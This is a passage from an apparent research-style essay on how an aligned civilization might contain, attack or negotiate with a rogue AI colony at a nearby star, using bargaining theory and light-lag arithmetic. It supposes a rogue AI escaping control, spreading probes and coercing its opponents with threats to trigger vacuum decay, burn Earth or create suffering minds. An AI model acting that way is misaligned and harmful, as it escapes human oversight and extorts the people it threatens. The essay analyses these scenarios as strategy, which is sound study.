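If defense has the advantage over attack, the colony is hard to remove, but the aligned side can more easily hold the stars around it. An advantage for attack makes both the colony and the outposts around it easier to destroy. The aligned side therefore faces a tradeoff between removing the colony and containing it, but not a strict choice of one or the other.

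One reason is that settlements become harder to take as they grow. The aligned side could have both advantages if it already had developed settlements at neighboring stars and attacked the colony while it was young. The rogue would have the same opportunity against the aligned side's new outposts. In the race with straight flights, neither side has more than a ten-year lead at any star along the central line within about 11 light-years of the far border. If industry doubles every year, a ten-year lead means a thousandfold difference in size, and even a three-year lead means a factor of eight. Most of these border stars would probably go to whichever side landed a few years earlier.

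Outposts at dim stars would need help even if defense were much easier than attack. A typical red dwarf emits less than a twentieth of the Sun's light, so a finished colony around a Sun-like star could overwhelm a red dwarf outpost even if attacking took 20 times the resources of defending. The aligned side would need to base its border defenses at brighter stars, or send power and ships to the dim ones well before an attack.

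A weakly garrisoned outpost could stop small probes for centuries, because destroying a 30-gram seed as it brakes takes far less force than defeating an army. To get a seed through, the rogue might first have to bombard the outpost, which would take more energy and could alert anyone at neighboring stars.

Containing the rogue could also make it possible to remove it later. In the race with detours, the rogue's region is closed off around year 117, when it holds about 130 stars. To overcome all of them at once at 20 to 1, the aligned side would need about 2,600 similar stars. Roughly that many lie within 56 light-years of home, and its ships could reach most of them by about year 102. It would then have to build swarms around them and bring their forces together, which could take many more decades. But the aligned side could keep adding stars, while the rogue could not. A strong defense would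 therefore delay the colony's defeat, perhaps for centuries, but would not make it permanently safe.

That argument fails if the rogue spreads as fast as the aligned side. The aligned side then never encircles it, and both keep gaining stars, so a strong defense could let the rogue keep most of what it has taken.

If attacking is easier than defending, the border might become a belt of ruined star systems. Each side would watch for new swarms and destroy them from a distance, so neither could build much near the other. This might keep the rogue's industry small but would be less effective against its probes, since even a small hidden factory could launch slow ones.

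## Would a settlement be better than a war?

The civilization and the rogue AI might do better to agree on who keeps what. Plans to remove or contain the colony assume instead that the two stay enemies. Millidge expects mature civilizations to leave one another alone even without an agreement, because a conqueror would lose more than it gained.

### Does conquest pay?

Millidge gives the example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Conquering a well-prepared neighboring galaxy would take far more energy than the neighbor used to resist, and what the AI captured would not make up for the loss. Its own galaxy is easy to defend. It therefore makes the most paperclips by converting its own galaxy and leaving the neighbor alone.

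The case for a settlement depends on the war using up more than the prize is worth. A high cost ratio doesn't establish that, because it leaves out the value of what the attacker would win. Intergalactic wars would last millions of years and perhaps billions, long enough to use up a good part of a galaxy's value. But a war between neighboring stars might be over in a century. If the attacker used the entire output of twenty Suns for that century, it would use as much energy as one Sun emits in 2,000 years, and the star it captured might shine for another five billion years.

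A patient paperclip maximizer that could win such a war would have good reason to start one. It might hold back because it doesn't have twenty stars, fears retaliation, or can settle empty stars with far fewer resources. All of that could change, so the aligned side shouldn't count on a rogue AI staying peacefully at its own star.

The aligned side might attack to stop the rogue AI from causing suffering, or to destroy a threat before it grows. It would probably not be fighting for energy. Millidge makes exceptions for attackers with ideological motives and for defenders too inexperienced to have prepared, and an aligned attack on a new colony could fall under both.

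The same motive may be useless against a finished colony. A commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* worries that if defense is dominant, nobody can fight a just war to end vast suffering caused by a distant civilization. Wiblin suggests that an attacker with a concrete aim, such as stopping something it opposes, might achieve it with fewer resources by negotiation or trade. That could work if the rogue AI only wants paperclips and the suffering is a side effect, since it might change its methods while giving up little. It is much less likely to work if the rogue AI wants the suffering.

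### Why both sides should prefer a deal

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that two rational states should nearly always have some deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

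In general, let p be the aligned side's chance of winning, and let a and r be what the war would cost the aligned side and the rogue AI, as shares of the value in dispute. Both prefer a deal to war if

p − a < share going to the aligned side < p + r

With p at 70% and costs of 10% each, any share between 60% and 80% would do.

The argument assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Here they could split the collectors around one star or divide up the nearby stars. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allot construction contracts. A lottery with the same odds as a war would spare both sides the damage, but only if the loser accepted the result. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really problems of commitment.

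Fearon also assumes that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake. The "locusts" in Carlsmith's talk love building weapons, so nobody could persuade them to give up an arms race. A paperclip maximizer would rather use the metal for paperclips, so it would be much easier to negotiate with.

The range of deals both sides would accept could still be very narrow. In the century-long war above, the attacker uses less than a millionth of the energy that the captured star would go on to produce. If that energy were all that fighting used up, the two sides could settle only if they agreed almost exactly on each side's chance of winning. But the aligned side would also count deaths and damage to Earth, and a side that dislikes risk will give up more to avoid a war.

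### Bargaining with old information

One obstacle to a deal is private information. If each state in the $100 example is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Fearon reasons that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement means at least one knows something the other doesn't. Asking each other doesn't help, because each can get better terms by misrepresenting its strength.

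Light-lag makes a settlement harder to negotiate. If the colony is ten light-years away, an offer and its reply take twenty years, so terms that matched the balance of power when the offer was sent would be out of date when the reply arrived. A young colony would want to appear stronger than it was, and the aligned side couldn't easily check. A copy of the rogue AI captured at home might reveal what it wants, but not what the colony has built.

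The aligned side could save time by negotiating while its fleet is on the way. Suppose a fleet leaves at half the speed of light for a colony ten light-years away, and the aligned side radios an offer from home on the same day. The offer arrives in year 10. The colony's reply reaches the fleet in year 13, nearly seven years before the fleet arrives, but doesn't reach home until year 20. These talks wouldn't delay the attack, and the offer might not warn the colony any earlier, since light from a visible launch would arrive with it. But the fleet would need the authority to accept or reject terms on its own.

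### Promises that neither side can trust

The other main obstacle is commitment. A growing rival could offer concessions now and in the future to avoid a preventive war, but once it is strong, it has no reason to keep making them. According to Fearon, the rival's growth would not be enough to explain the war without this problem.

Suppose the aligned side has a 90% chance of beating the young colony but only a 30% chance once the swarm is finished, and each side would lose 5% of the star's value by fighting. Attacking now is then worth 85% of the star to the aligned side. Once the swarm is finished, the rogue AI would rather fight than give up more than 35%. Nearly all of the star's value comes after that point, so nothing the young colony could hand over now would make up the difference. The aligned side therefore attacks, even though both sides would prefer a binding deal that gave the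 aligned side 90%.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states on Earth and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them builds superintelligence. A colony that doubles every year creates the same temptation to strike first.

As part of a settlement, the rogue AI could agree to stop growing at a certain size. Telescopes could check this by measuring the colony's waste heat, but a beam fired from ten light-years away would arrive twenty years after a breach, because the evidence and the beam would each take ten years to travel. Armed inspectors inside the system might respond within a week, when the colony had grown by about 1%. A limit on growth is therefore credible only if the rogue AI accepts an enemy garrison in its system while the AI is still weak.

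Even a garrison couldn't verify a promise by the rogue AI to keep no hidden seeds, and it would struggle to verify a promise to send no more probes.

The rogue AI also has reasons to distrust the aligned side. The colony grows stronger in its first decades, but over the following centuries the aligned side may settle thousands of stars around it and become strong enough to break the agreement. Each side would therefore be tempted to strike first during some period. Each could build an AI whose only goal was to uphold the treaty, but neither could be sure from a distance that the other's machines were running it.

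### Taking resources or denying them

An attacker that wants the colony's resources has to capture them in usable condition, while one that only wants to deny them to the rogue AI can wreck them. MacAskill suggested that a defender could threaten to destroy its own resources, which might deter a paperclip maximizer that wanted the star. The threat would not deter an aligned side that wanted the colony's industry destroyed anyway.

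A commenter under Carlsmith's talk drew the same distinction. The commenter had put defense dominance at about 80%, and a reader asked how this could be consistent with the possibility of vacuum decay, which would destroy everything. The commenter answered that the estimate was only about whether resources can be easily protected from others who want them, and that vacuum decay wouldn't get anyone any resources.

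A reply suggested an exception, in which someone who wanted to use resources quickly might trigger the decay in their own territory. The space around it would soon be destroyed, so slower rivals would have less reason to fight over it. The commenter agreed this was possible in principle.

Vacuum decay is possible only if empty space is not already in its most stable state. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, to a boulder resting in a valley with a deeper valley beyond the next hill. Quantum physics would allow the field to tunnel through the hill. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* that the new vacuum would destroy things by deeply altering the effective laws of physics.

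No one knows whether technology could trigger it. The commenter based their guess of about 40% on reports from the best-informed people they had heard from. *Destroying the universe* gives a 70% chance that the Higgs field is in such a higher valley, but concludes that deliberately triggering its decay is "probably not possible."

Jordan Stone's personal estimate is 50%, which assumes that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything physics allows. A reader objected that we can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. This objection makes both 40% and 50% look high.

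### Bargaining under a threat of destruction

Even a small chance that such a weapon works would change the negotiations. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about a survey of physicists, lists a threat made to gain supremacy as a possible motive for triggering decay. If war were certain to end in vacuum decay, it would be worth nothing to either side, and both would prefer almost any division. Acceptable deals would then range from nearly 0% to nearly 100% regardless of military strength, so even a tiny colony could demand half of everything.

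The rogue AI couldn't prove that it had the weapon, because a successful test would destroy both sides. Any colony could therefore bluff. The aligned side might refuse all demands backed by this threat so as not to reward them, but if the threat were real, refusing could lead to the destruction of both sides.

A rogue AI's threat to trigger vacuum decay is more believable the less it would lose by carrying it out. It would lose billions of years of paperclips if it had a secure star, but might lose nothing if it faced complete eradication. If vacuum decay is feasible, trying to destroy every replicator could therefore be the most dangerous thing the aligned side does, and leaving the rogue AI a star could be safer.

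Less extreme threats raise similar problems. The colony could threaten to burn Earth, or to create suffering minds because the aligned side cares about them. If the AI cares only about paperclips, the aligned side could threaten to destroy those, but it would have no equivalent threat.

### The cost of keeping the peace

Keeping the peace also takes resources. Stone expects star systems to bear a "standing army resource cost," maintaining debris fields and constant surveillance even if defense is highly dominant, because a laser could destroy an unprepared system without warning. Millidge's defenders can also never safely concentrate their industry in one fixed place.

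*The Causes of War*, a political science lecture, lists the costs of peace as a separate reason why rational parties might fight. Guarding against the colony with 1% of the Sun's output would take the aligned side as much energy over 200,000 years as the century-long war. A side that was certain to win and could then stop guarding would eventually save energy by fighting.

Even after winning a war, the aligned side would need to guard against dormant seeds and escaped probes, so victory would free only some of the resources used for defense. Risking Earth to free those resources would make little sense unless the colony was also causing suffering or becoming more dangerous.

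| | Attack | Guarded border | Agreed division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very high during the war, then the cost of guarding against survivors | Continues indefinitely and rises if the rogue arms or spreads | Lower if both sides limit their weapons, but inspection and defense continue |
| Main risk | Defeat, retaliation or hidden survivors | Probes get through, or the colony becomes stronger | The rogue AI cheats, or the aligned side does |
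| Can the aligned side change course? | Hardly, because it can't undo the damage | Yes, it can still attack or negotiate | Partly, but a colony that has grown under the agreement is harder to attack |

A guarded border looks better than an immediate attack on a finished colony, provided the border can hold. It leaves the aligned side its other options. Neither side's strength is changing quickly enough to create much pressure to strike first, which also makes an agreement easier to keep.

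Waiting is much riskier against a young colony because the chance to win with few resources may disappear within a few years. The aligned side could send a fleet and offer to let the rogue AI keep part of the system if it accepts a garrison. If the rogue AI refuses or doesn't answer, the fleet can still attack on schedule.
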